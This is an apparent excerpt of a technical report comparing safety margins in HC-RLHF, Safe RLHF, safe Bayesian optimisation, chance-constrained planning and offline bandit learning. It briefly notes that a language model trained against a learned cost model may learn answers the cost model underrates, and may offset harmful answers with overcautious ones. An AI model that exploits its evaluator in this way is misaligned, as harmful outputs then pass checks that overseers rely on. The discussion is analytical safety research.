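The fairness experiments never varied the inflation factor, but a newer algorithm for training language models, Chittepu and colleagues' HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback), uses a much wider margin than theirs. It tightens the constraint during training and applies an ordinary safety test afterwards. The margin is at least 10 times, and perhaps almost 50 times, as wide as the interval in the safety test, although it looks only a little wider than the usual doubling because the formula multiplies one interval by 2 and another by 4.

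### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers commonly refine a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

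A single score works badly when helpfulness and safety conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better than a refusal but does more harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to judge the two separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer.

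Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily ensure this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. The language model has to maximise the average reward while keeping

average cost ≤ τ,

where τ (tau) is a threshold that the developer chooses. In the notation used so far, g is the average cost minus τ. Dai and colleagues set τ to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two, to make harmful answers rarer. The lower threshold is a kind of margin, but a fixed one that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

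Training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), which sets the weight given to harm. The language model is trained to maximise reward minus λ times cost. λ rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls once it is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100, and all of them gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than adjusting λ during training.

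After the three rounds, human reviewers judged 2.5% of the answers harmful, compared with 53% for the starting model. So Safe RLHF can greatly reduce harm without a confidence bound. But it has no safety test, so it can't limit the probability of returning a model that breaks the constraint.

### The formula for the margin

HC-RLHF keeps the reward, the cost and the multiplier, but replaces the limit during training with

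average cost + K × s ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the cost from one answer to the next, and

K = 4 × t / √B + 2 × t / √n₂.

Here n₂ is again the number of safety records, B is the batch size, and each t is the usual multiplier for its sample size. The part with n₂ is the familiar doubled interval. The part with B is there because a language model trains on a small batch of answers at a time, and an average over one batch is much noisier than an average over all the data. The interval for a batch average has width t × s / √B.

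Like earlier designers, Chittepu and colleagues widen the interval to offset selection optimism. They justify the numbers 4 and 2 only in a footnote, where they report that these values gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness. The paper includes no results for other values.

The average and standard deviation change as the language model changes during training, so HC-RLHF uses running estimates. Each graphics processor (GPU) stores the costs of its 256 most recent answers, and the program pools them across GPUs. With four GPUs, the estimates come from 1,024 answers, some of them written by slightly earlier versions of the model.

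### How wide is the margin?

Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 safety records, so the interval in the safety test is 1.28 × s / √4,000, or 0.020 standard deviations. Doubling it would give K = 0.04.

The batch term is much larger, but its exact size depends on what B counts. Each of the four processors handled 16 prompts at a time with two answers to each, which makes 32 answers per processor and 128 in total. The paper describes B as the batch size at each training step, which could mean either 32 or 128. It also describes K as depending on the number of samples used in the estimates, which would make B 1,024.

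| B | Batch term | Safety term | K | K relative to the interval in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 48 times |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 24 times |
| 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 10 times |

Under either of the first two readings, the batch term makes up more than 90% of the margin and doesn't shrink as the data grow. With B = 32, increasing the safety data from 4,000 to 4 million records would reduce K only from 0.97 to 0.93. The margin therefore behaves more like the constant ξ in RobinHood's consistency proof than like a widened interval. Both the margin and ξ keep the search away from the limit however much data there is.

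Such a wide margin is hard to justify by sampling error. In their larger experiment, Chittepu and colleagues had 72,000 training records, roughly 18 times as many as in the safety data, so an average over all the candidate data would have very little noise. If there is no selection optimism, the earlier calculation gives a candidate exactly on the limit an 89% chance of passing with a factor of 2 and a 99% chance with a factor of 3. With HC-RLHF's margin, such a candidate would clear the safety test's threshold by at least 11 standard errors, and by about 60 if B is 32.

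Each batch is noisy, but the trained model depends on many batches. At 64 prompts per batch, one pass through 72,000 prompts takes 1,125 batches. The multiplier responds to all of them, so lucky and unlucky batches largely cancel out. The language model also writes new answers each time it sees a prompt, so it can't keep benefiting from one lucky set of answers. It can still adapt too closely to the prompts themselves, and this matters more when there are only 1,000 of them.

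### A wide margin changes what the model learns

The extra term hardly affects which answers the training discourages when K is small, but it has a large effect when K is close to 1, because the language model can also meet the limit by reducing the spread of its costs.

Let c be the cost of one answer and m the average cost. In the formula that Chittepu and colleagues derive for training, the answer's penalty is

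λ × (c + K × (c² − 2mc) / (2s)).

If c rises by a small amount, the penalty rises by λ × (1 + K × z) times that amount, where z is how many standard deviations c is above the average. The table shows this rate as a multiple of λ.

| Cost of the answer | K = 0.04 (doubling only) | K = 0.50 | K = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above average | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
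| 2 standard deviations below average | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

At K = 0.97, training puts almost three times as much pressure on a very harmful answer as on an average one. For answers that are already very safe, the sign reverses and the margin slightly favours a higher cost, because unusually low costs also increase the standard deviation.

The emphasis on the worst answers may be useful. A limit on average cost lets a model offset harmful answers to some prompts with needlessly cautious answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A large K makes such offsetting harder, because a mixture of harmful and overcautious answers has a large spread. But this emphasis changes the goal of training, and it would help or hurt even if the developer had unlimited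 data and needed no safety margin.

### Thirty trials without a failure

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. Each run used 1,000 training records, resampled from a larger set, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They then measured each model's average cost on a large separate dataset. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and satisfied the constraint.

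With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. This is just below the permitted 10%, so the experiment barely supports the guarantee. The same limit applies to the rate of No Solution Found (NSF).

The safety test never had a bad candidate to reject, so the experiment shows nothing about how well the test works. Training did produce acceptable candidates, as one would expect with such a wide margin. However, the experiment did not include a comparison with a narrower margin or with Safe RLHF, and the threshold of zero was probably easy to meet.

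The reason is that the cost model learns from comparisons between answers, which determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all its predictions unchanged. Dai and colleagues gave zero a meaning by also training their cost model on labels marking each answer as safe or harmful, so that harmful answers would tend to have positive costs. Chittepu and colleagues did not train on such labels.

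Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, 2026) later used another cost model trained only on comparisons and found that the starting model's average cost was already about zero. If the same was true in the 30 trials, the constraint did little more than require that training not make the model more harmful on average.

### Stricter thresholds

A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, a model from Meta, with five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Each threshold had only one trial, so a different random seed could have changed some of the results.

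The pattern is still unsurprising. A method without a margin may end up well below a loose limit, but it ends close to a strict one, so its average cost is slightly too high about half the time. Any reasonable margin would correct this. For example, a developer could train Safe RLHF with a threshold of −12 to meet −9. The paper reports only whether each model met its threshold, not its average cost, so it is unclear how far Safe RLHF missed.

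The safety test may also have played no part in HC-RLHF's success at the strict thresholds. In the published pseudocode, the test compares the bound on the average cost with zero, without subtracting τ. This makes no difference at τ = 0, but at τ = −12 such a test would accept a model with an average cost of −1. The program itself may account for τ, but if it follows the pseudocode, training alone kept the cost below −12.

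### Was it the margin that helped?

Chittepu and colleagues also compared the quality of the answers. When their cost model classified both methods' answers as safe, their reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher 70% of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. The same two models guided the training, so these results may partly reflect how well each method optimised for their scores.

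OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini provided a more independent comparison. It judged the answers to 83 safety-related prompts overall, giving priority to harmlessness, and the answers to 100 other prompts separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column of the table, calculated from the wins and losses, gives the probability that two equally good methods would differ by at least as much as these did.

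| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins | Probability if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Overall | 28% | 55% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35% | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% | Under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% | 10% |

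HC-RLHF leads in every row, so the improvement is probably real. But the lead is larger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. A wider safety margin alone should have made HC-RLHF safer and, if anything, less helpful.

Other parts of the training did differ. HC-RLHF used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which samples two answers to each prompt and compares each one's score with the other's. Safe RLHF's published version uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional model to predict the scores and is sensitive to its settings. Chittepu and colleagues built on the Safe RLHF code and don't mention replacing PPO for the comparison. A better-suited training method could easily explain a gain in helpfulness.

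The comparison may also have put Safe RLHF at a disadvantage. Both methods used the new cost model, which did not use the safe and harmful labels. Dai and colleagues regard those labels as crucial to their method, because they make zero the boundary between safe and harmful, and the multiplier rises or falls depending on which side of zero the cost is.

At τ = 0, the widened limit may not have been active at the end of training. The cost model gave 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers a cost below zero. If costs follow a normal distribution, the average cost was about two standard deviations below zero. Even the widest reading of the margin puts the limit less than one standard deviation below zero, so a smaller K might have led to much the same model.

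One could isolate the effect of the margin by training HC-RLHF with both coefficients set to zero, then to 1 and 2, and keeping everything else the same. Thresholds of −9 and −12 would be more informative than zero. Until someone does this, HC-RLHF is evidence that a model trained with a very wide margin can be useful, but not that the margin is necessary.

### The bound covers cost, not harm

The safety test limits the risk that the average *learned cost* is too high. If the cost model gives a low score to a harmful answer, both training and the test will treat that answer as safe. Neither more safety data nor a wider interval would reveal the mistake.

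Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In each of Dai and colleagues' three rounds, the cost model matched people's judgments about which of two answers was more harmful only 74% to 76% of the time. It was better at separating safe from harmful answers, with an accuracy of 85% to 96%. The margin gives generous protection against sampling error, but that error is tiny by comparison, at 0.016 standard deviations in HC-RLHF's safety test.

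Training can also worsen the larger error, the bias in the cost model. A language model trained to lower its cost may produce answers that the cost model scores too low, just as a search finds predictors whose estimates look good by chance. Testing on fresh prompts removes luck in the data, but the safety test uses the same cost model as the training, so the bias remains. Using an independent cost model or human reviewers in the safety test would address this bias more directly than increasing K.

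Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) study a related problem in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, POSTPI, also ends with a safety test, but it aims to guarantee a policy's performance using human preferences when the true reward is unknown.

### Later versions of the idea

The UMass Amherst group has since tried other ways to be cautious. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* introduces RAD, which compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting model's instead of adding a margin to the average cost. The developer decides how much weight to give the most harmful answers. HC-RLHF's large K does something similar, but as a side effect.

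In experiments with three random seeds, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. Five of the seven versions of RAD scored higher, at 94% to 97%, and the other two scored 92% and 88%. The highest-scoring version considered only the answers with the highest cost scores, and it was less helpful than Safe RLHF. The experiments didn't include HC-RLHF, so they can't show which approach's caution is more effective.

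Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, returned to a plain limit on average cost. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. In the simplest version of LARA, the model writes several answers, and the program picks the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost. A small set of prompts is enough to calculate the λ that just meets the limit.

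LARA's experiments come closer to testing extra caution, because they vary λ while keeping everything else the same. For the Llama model, raising λ from the calculated value of 0.6 to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only marginally less harmful, according to separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between the settings. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, which suggests that its ratings largely reflected general quality. The same tendency could have made HC-RLHF's answers seem less harmful because they were more helpful.

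For developers who want a margin, the LARA paper suggests recalculating λ on many resampled sets of prompts and using one of the higher values. Unlike HC-RLHF's batch term, this margin would shrink as the number of prompts grew. The paper offers the method as a heuristic and does not prove or test it.

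## What happens when no separate test follows the widened bound?

If the margin in HC-RLHF had been too narrow, the safety test would still have rejected the resulting model. Many other methods widen a bound and then act on it without a separate test, so too small a widening factor leads to broken constraints instead of a rejection.

### Tuning a machine while it runs

Suppose an engineer wants to tune the controller of a walking robot. The only way to test a setting is to run the robot with it, and a bad setting may break the robot. Every setting the algorithm tries must therefore satisfy the safety constraint, not just the final one. Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for this problem, and the best known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It works outwards from a setting known to be safe.

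After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at every untried setting and gives a standard deviation, or spread, for each prediction. The spread is small near settings already tried and grows with distance. In the simplest version, a setting counts as safe if

predicted g + β × predicted spread ≤ 0,

where g is the required performance minus the actual performance. Among the settings that look safe, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best or might extend the safe region, and tries the one it is least certain about.

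Practitioners often set β to 2, but this does not double an ordinary interval. For a single prediction from a correct model, a 95% upper bound needs 1.64 spreads and a 99% bound needs 2.33. With δ = 0.01, β = 2 therefore corresponds to an inflation factor k of 0.86. Doubling the interval would require a β of about 4.7.

The bound also has to hold for every setting and after every trial, to allow for selection optimism. SafeOpt keeps the narrowest range it has computed for each setting, so a lucky early estimate continues to count even if later data are less favourable.

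### The β that theory requires

A β that covers all settings and trials at once is

β = B + (R / √v) × √(ln det(I + K/v) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is larger for functions with higher peaks and faster changes. R limits the measurement noise, v is the noise variance assumed in the model, I is the identity matrix, and K is the matrix of similarities assumed by the model between the tried settings. The second term grows as the algorithm tries more settings.

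Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb for β instead, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Older formulas for β gave such wide intervals that the algorithm often couldn't try anything new. Newer formulas give narrower intervals but still need B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a machine. Engineers can't find a good β by trial and error either, because each failed attempt may damage the machine.

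One simulation tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 simulated datasets for each. In 27% of the datasets, the function fell outside the predicted range at some point. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the range must have held almost always for some functions and failed almost always for others.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run and δ = 0.01. Performance in the table is the share of the distance from the safety limit to the best possible result that a run covered.

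| Choice of β | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below the permitted 1%, but a low average doesn't help a user whose function is the worst one. The guarantee is supposed to hold for any function within the limit B.

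The correct B produced no violations in a million runs, so the formula probably gives wider intervals than most functions need. The extra width prevented almost a third of runs from starting, and doubling B prevented more than two thirds. A constant between 2 and 10 might have worked better for many of these functions, but Fiedler and colleagues did not test one.

These runs also used a correct limit on how quickly the function can change from one setting to the next, which some popular versions of SafeOpt lack. This limit gives some protection even when β is too small.

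A derived β can still fail if other parts of the model are wrong. Fiedler and colleagues set up the model as if results changed four times more slowly across settings than they do. On the worst function, 9.4% of runs then broke the constraint, even though B was correct.

### Taking β out of the safety rule

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, LoSBO, no longer uses β to decide what is safe. It needs a limit L on how much performance can change per unit of distance between settings, and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial gives a result y and the required performance is h, LoSBO accepts any setting within a distance of

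(y − E − h) / L.

For example, if y = 1.5, E = 0.1, h = 1 and L = 2, every setting within 0.2 of the one just tried is safe. The rule uses no statistical model and can't fail as long as both limits are correct.

LoSBO still uses β to choose among the safe settings, and Fiedler and colleagues left it at 2. They recorded no violations, and almost every run started. Final performance was 90.9%, the best in the comparison. As in a Seldonian algorithm, a poorly chosen factor in the search can reduce performance but not safety.

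The weak point is L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true function and added 10%, which a real user can't do. Engineers can at least understand what L means, unlike the value of an RKHS norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter account for control engineers, suggests deriving L from the physics of the machine or from a detailed simulation.

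Other researchers kept β and tried to estimate B from the data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate many random functions that fit the trials so far and take one of the highest norms among them as B. Under their theorem, 93 random functions are enough for 95% confidence that B has a 95% probability of being high enough. The theorem assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. If the real function is rougher than the random ones tend to be, the estimate can be too low.

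A third approach adjusts β during the run. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) starts from the observation that no fixed B gives a formal guarantee in practice, because nobody knows the right value. The algorithm instead keeps a score that rises after each violation and falls slightly after each safe trial. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, explain how the score sets β:

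β = Φ⁻¹((score + 1) / 2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. A score of 0.5 gives a β of 0.67, and a score of 0.95 gives 1.96. At a score of 1, β becomes infinite and no new setting counts as safe.

This rule keeps the share of violations over the whole run at or below a level the user chooses, without any assumption about B. But it adjusts in response to violations, so it suits problems where a few are tolerable. In a run of 20 trials, a single violation is 5%. Avery and colleagues tested their version, which compares each new action with an estimate of what the standard treatment would have achieved, on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings.

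Most practitioners have adopted none of these methods. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most applications still fix β at a value such as 2 or 3. According to the review, this can produce usefully cautious behaviour but often invalidates the guarantee. In one application it mentions, with β = 2, the developers traced safety violations to wrong settings in the Gaussian process, a problem that a wider interval may not have fixed.

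### Planning for sampled scenarios

Stochastic programming, a branch of operations research, has long used a different kind of margin. Suppose a power company wants the cheapest set of plants that will meet demand on at least 95% of days. It can't check every possible day, so it samples 1,000 and looks for the cheapest set that meets demand on enough of them. If it allows 5% of the sampled days to fail, the search will tend to pick a set that happens to do better on those days than on others. The company can protect itself by allowing fewer than 5% of the sampled days to fail.

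Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, worked out when this is enough. The next table shows the effect for individual plans. A bad plan is one that fails on slightly more than 5% of all days, and a good plan is one that fails on 3%.

| Failures allowed in the sample | A bad plan looks acceptable | At least one of 100 independent bad plans does | A good plan looks acceptable |
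|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no margin) | 54% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 4% | 8% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 12% | 55% |
| 2% | almost 0% | under 0.01% | 3% |

A 4% limit protects well against one bad plan but not against a search through 100 of them. A 2% limit protects against the search, but it also rules out nearly all plans that fail on 3% of days, so the company must build more plants than it needs. With more scenarios, a smaller margin gives the same protection.

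There is a second way to add a margin, which is to require every scenario that counts as a success to succeed with some room to spare. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) restates a theorem by Luedtke and Ahmed that combines the two. The probability that the sampled problem accepts any plan that breaks the real constraint is at most

⌈1/θ⌉ × ⌈2LD/γ⌉ⁿ × exp(−2N(ε − α − θ)²).

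ε is the real limit on failures, α is the stricter limit used in the sample, N is the number of scenarios, and n is the number of quantities the company has to decide. D is the size of the search region, L limits how fast a scenario's outcome changes with the plan, and γ is the room to spare. The proof allows any θ between 0 and ε − α. ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The first two factors replace the number of candidate plans, which is infinite when the quantities are continuous. This works because plans that are very close together have nearly the same outcomes, so the room to spare lets the proof treat them as one.

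With ten quantities, ε = 0.05, α = 0.025, θ = 0.005 and 2LD/γ = 200, the company would need about 77,000 scenarios to bring the probability down to 5%. With α = 0 it would need only about 15,000, but the plan would then have to work in all of them, which could be very expensive. Like the formula for β, the theorem covers the worst case and requires more scenarios than most problems need.

*Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) treats α as a design parameter, which the user may set below ε to compensate for the difference between the sample and reality. Another option is to return to a separate test. The experiments in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) solve the sampled problem without a stricter limit and then check each solution on separate scenarios. The check compares the observed success rate with the required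 one without a confidence interval, so a solution exactly on the real limit would pass about half the time.

### Learning from logged decisions

A website can learn a better rule for choosing advertisements from records of its past choices. The old rule made those choices, so the algorithm has to reweight the records to estimate how a new rule would perform. If the old rule showed an advertisement 1% of the time and the new one would always show it, each record of that advertisement counts 100 times. A few lucky clicks can then make a bad rule look excellent.

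Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) proposed adding a penalty for this uncertainty. In the notation of Sakhi, Faury and Vasile (2020), in *Improving Offline Contextual Bandits with Distributional Robustness*, a success has a cost of −1 and a failure a cost of 0, and the algorithm picks the rule with the lowest value of

average reweighted cost + penalty factor × s / √n.

This has the same form as the t bound, with the penalty factor in place of k × t. But the bound is now the objective, and there is no fixed limit to meet. If the factor is too small, the website adopts a rule that does worse than expected, possibly worse than the old one.

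The ad the algorithm chooses can depend on the penalty factor. Suppose there are 10,000 records. The old rule showed advertisement A 1% of the time, and 5 of those 100 visitors clicked. It showed advertisement B half the time, and 4% of those visitors clicked. The standard error of the estimated click rate is 0.022 for always showing A and 0.003 for always showing B. With a penalty factor below about 0.5, the algorithm chooses A based on five clicks. With a larger factor, it chooses B.

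Swaminathan and Joachims treated the factor as a setting to tune. Sakhi and colleagues object that performance depends heavily on such settings, and they derive a value instead. Their method computes the worst average cost that could result from changing the records' weights within a limit. That limit comes from a standard table of the chi-squared distribution and depends only on δ and the number of records.

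For one of the distance measures, the worst case equals the average plus √3.84 = 1.96 standard errors when δ = 0.05, as long as none of the new weights would be negative. The automatic calibration therefore gives the ordinary 95% interval, with no widening.

Sakhi and colleagues report that these intervals contain the true value often enough in simulations and are much narrower than intervals with a finite-sample guarantee. But their theorem applies to a rule fixed in advance and to very large samples. The algorithm then searches the same records for the rule with the lowest upper bound, and the calibration does not correct for the optimism this selection introduces. The method therefore uses a principled interval instead of one tuned for performance, but it gives no guarantee for the rule that the search picks.

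### Widths derived for training with human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the widths for language models from a proof. It requires every version of the model used during training to satisfy the constraints, including the slightly altered versions the algorithm tries to find a direction for improvement.

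At each step, their algorithm collects new answers from the current model and asks evaluators whether each is harmless. From these judgements it estimates the slack in every constraint and subtracts an interval width. It then limits the size of the update so that no constraint can lose more than half its remaining slack. The width has three parts, which cover answers cut off before the end, the bias from having few evaluators, and random variation between answers. The last part is

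(G + S) × √(2 × (ln(2(2m + 1)/δ) + 1/4) / N),

where N is the number of answers, m is the number of constraints and G is the largest possible score. S limits how strongly a small change in the evaluators' votes can change the estimated score. The factor 2m + 1 divides δ among all the estimates made in one step.

The derived width is far too large for the paper's own experiment. In the synthetic test, G is 6.67 and S is about 790, because estimated scores become extremely sensitive when nearly all evaluators agree. With three constraints, 2,048 answers and δ = 0.05, the last part of the width alone is about 60. The three constraints started with a slack of 0.26 to 0.52, so the algorithm could not have taken a step with this width.

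Chen and colleagues therefore measured the standard error from the data and multiplied it by 2.50 in the synthetic test and by 2.86 for a language model. They also set the limit on the constraints' curvature to five times the largest value they had measured, which is another safety factor chosen by hand. The proof allows a failure probability of δ at each step, so a run of 2,000 steps at δ = 0.05 has no overall guarantee. Dividing δ by the number of steps would fix this and raise the multiplier in the formula only from about 2.4 to 3.7.

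In the synthetic test, the algorithm never produced a version of the model that broke a constraint, across ten runs of 2,000 steps at each of two noise levels. A method that satisfies the constraints only on average broke them at about two thirds of its steps, but its final reward was closer to the best possible. At the lower noise level, it fell short by 0.08, compared with 0.58 for the algorithm. In three runs with the language model Qwen2.5-3B, using simulated evaluators, the algorithm's estimated slack never fell below zero. It raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the other method reached 2.94.

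Chen and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons used to estimate the direction of improvement, which narrows the interval around that estimate, but they did not vary the multiplier. The reward gap fell from 0.58 to 0.48 with no violations, so the original intervals were wider than necessary in this test.

### Why similar factors give different protection

Dividing each of these multipliers by the one-sided normal value for its δ gives the equivalent inflation factor k, which makes them easier to compare.

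| Method | δ | Multiplier | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with the usual constant | 0.01 | 2 | 0.9 |
| SafeOpt with the formula and the correct B | 0.01 | over 10 | over 4.3 |
| Logged decisions, automatic calibration | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, synthetic test | 0.05 | 2.50 | 1.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, language model | 0.10 | 2.86 | 2.2 |

Only the SafeOpt experiments varied the multiplier and counted violations. The constant of 2 failed there partly because it gives a narrower interval than an ordinary one for the requested δ. The formula with B = 2.5 gives a larger β but still failed on some functions, because a Gaussian process must predict results at untried settings. If the function is rougher than the model assumes, the predicted spread is too small, and no standard multiplier corrects for that.

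Chen and colleagues' algorithm worked with a much smaller factor than the SafeOpt formula requires. It collects new answers after choosing each version of the model, so luck in the earlier data doesn't carry over into the new estimate. Each step therefore includes something close to a safety test, although the algorithm still has to predict how far the next update will move the constraints. A search over logged decisions or sampled scenarios compares every candidate on the same records, and a factor of 1.2 leaves little room for the resulting selection optimism.

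## Can the margin be calculated instead of guessed?

Doubling a confidence interval corresponds to an exact number of solutions that a search can safely compare, even though the doubling looks like a rough guess.

The insulin algorithm divides δ among its tests, a method statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. If a search compares m solutions, each bound gets an error probability of δ/m, so each m corresponds to an inflation factor k.

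With the t bound and δ = 0.05, doubling is a Bonferroni correction for about 100 candidates, as the insulin example showed.

The width of a Hoeffding confidence interval is proportional to √ln(1/δ). Doubling the width multiplies the logarithm by four, which is the same as replacing δ with δ⁴. The doubled bound therefore covers δ / δ⁴ = δ⁻³ candidates, or 8,000 when δ = 0.05.

Both figures assume that the candidate data and the safety data are the same size. With a 40/60 split, part of the extra width has to account for noise in the candidate average. The table shows how many candidates doubling the width covers, assuming large samples.

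| δ | t bound, equal split | t bound, 40/60 split | Hoeffding, equal split | Hoeffding, 40/60 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19 | 5 to 6 | 1,000 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 14 | 8,000 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 6,100 | 140 | 1,000,000 | 2,200 |

With a 20/80 split, doubling the interval is only enough for one candidate, whichever bound is used and whatever the value of δ. A fixed factor of two can therefore amount to anything from no correction for multiple comparisons to a correction for a million of them.

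A designer can also calculate the factor from the number of candidates. With the t bound, an equal split and δ = 0.05, the factor is 1.6 for ten candidates, 2.4 for a thousand and 3.2 for a million. Because it grows slowly, a rough count is good enough. But a search over continuous weights has no finite number of candidates to count, and the correction ignores the fact that similar candidates tend to have similar errors.

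If the candidates are on a list, an algorithm can take their similarity into account. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction called the sup-t bound. The algorithm estimates from the data how the errors in the estimates vary together. It then simulates many sets of errors with the same pattern and finds the multiplier that the largest error exceeds in only a fraction δ of them. For 100 candidates, δ = 0.05 and an equal split, this gives a factor of 2.0 if the estimates are independent, 1.4 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, and 1.15 if the correlation is 0.99. A search that only tries slight variations on one predictor may therefore need a factor well below 2.

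The correction costs little when more data are almost free, as in planning problems where a computer can simulate the scenarios. ACCESS, the method that *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* presents, treats the margin as something to search for. It solves many small problems, each with its limits tightened by a different amount, and then checks all the solutions on a large separate set of scenarios. A certified version requires the measured success rate to exceed the target by

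√(ln(N/δ) / (2V)),

where N is the number of candidate solutions and V the number of scenarios. With a thousand candidates, a million scenarios and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for a single candidate. In the experiments, the certified version met the constraint on every problem. Even in the worst setting, its solutions were on average only 0.64% worse than the best that any method found, compared with 0.04% for the version without the margin. A university can't simulate a million real students, so it would pay far more for the same protection.

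### One term for each source of error

The two-term margin from *Variants*, described earlier, adds the intervals for the two parts of the data. For any split, the equivalent factor is

k = 1 + √(safety records / candidate records).

For the earlier model with the t bound and δ = 0.05, the table shows how the factor changes with the split and how often a candidate exactly on the limit would pass the safety test. The last column assumes selection optimism of 0.82 candidate standard errors, the moderate amount used before.

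| Candidate / safety data | Equivalent k | Chance of passing, no optimism | Chance of passing, moderate optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 4.0 | 94% | 78% |
| 40% / 60% | 2.2 | 90% | 74% |
| 50% / 50% | 2.0 | 88% | 72% |
| 90% / 10% | 1.33 | 70% | 60% |

The formula adapts sensibly to the split and needs only the two sample sizes, but the 90/10 row shows that it leaves out a source of error. The term for the safety data predicts the width of the interval in the test, but no term covers the error in the average at the centre of that interval. That error is large when there are few safety records.

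The formula also has no term for selection optimism. It allows 1.64 candidate standard errors for the candidate data, and once optimism reaches that amount, the chance of passing is 50% with any split. In the search over 100 independent predictors, optimism exceeded this allowance, at 2.1 to 2.5 standard errors. *Variants* recommends the formula for very unequal splits but reports no experiments with it.

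The same project also removes some accidental widening. If a rate appears three times in a constraint, a simple program may compute three intervals for it, with error probabilities of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8. The project's improved version computes one interval, whose error probability is their sum, 7δ/8. At δ = 0.05, the widest of the three intervals is almost 1.5 times as wide as the single one. Doubling the widths of the separate intervals would also double this unintended excess.

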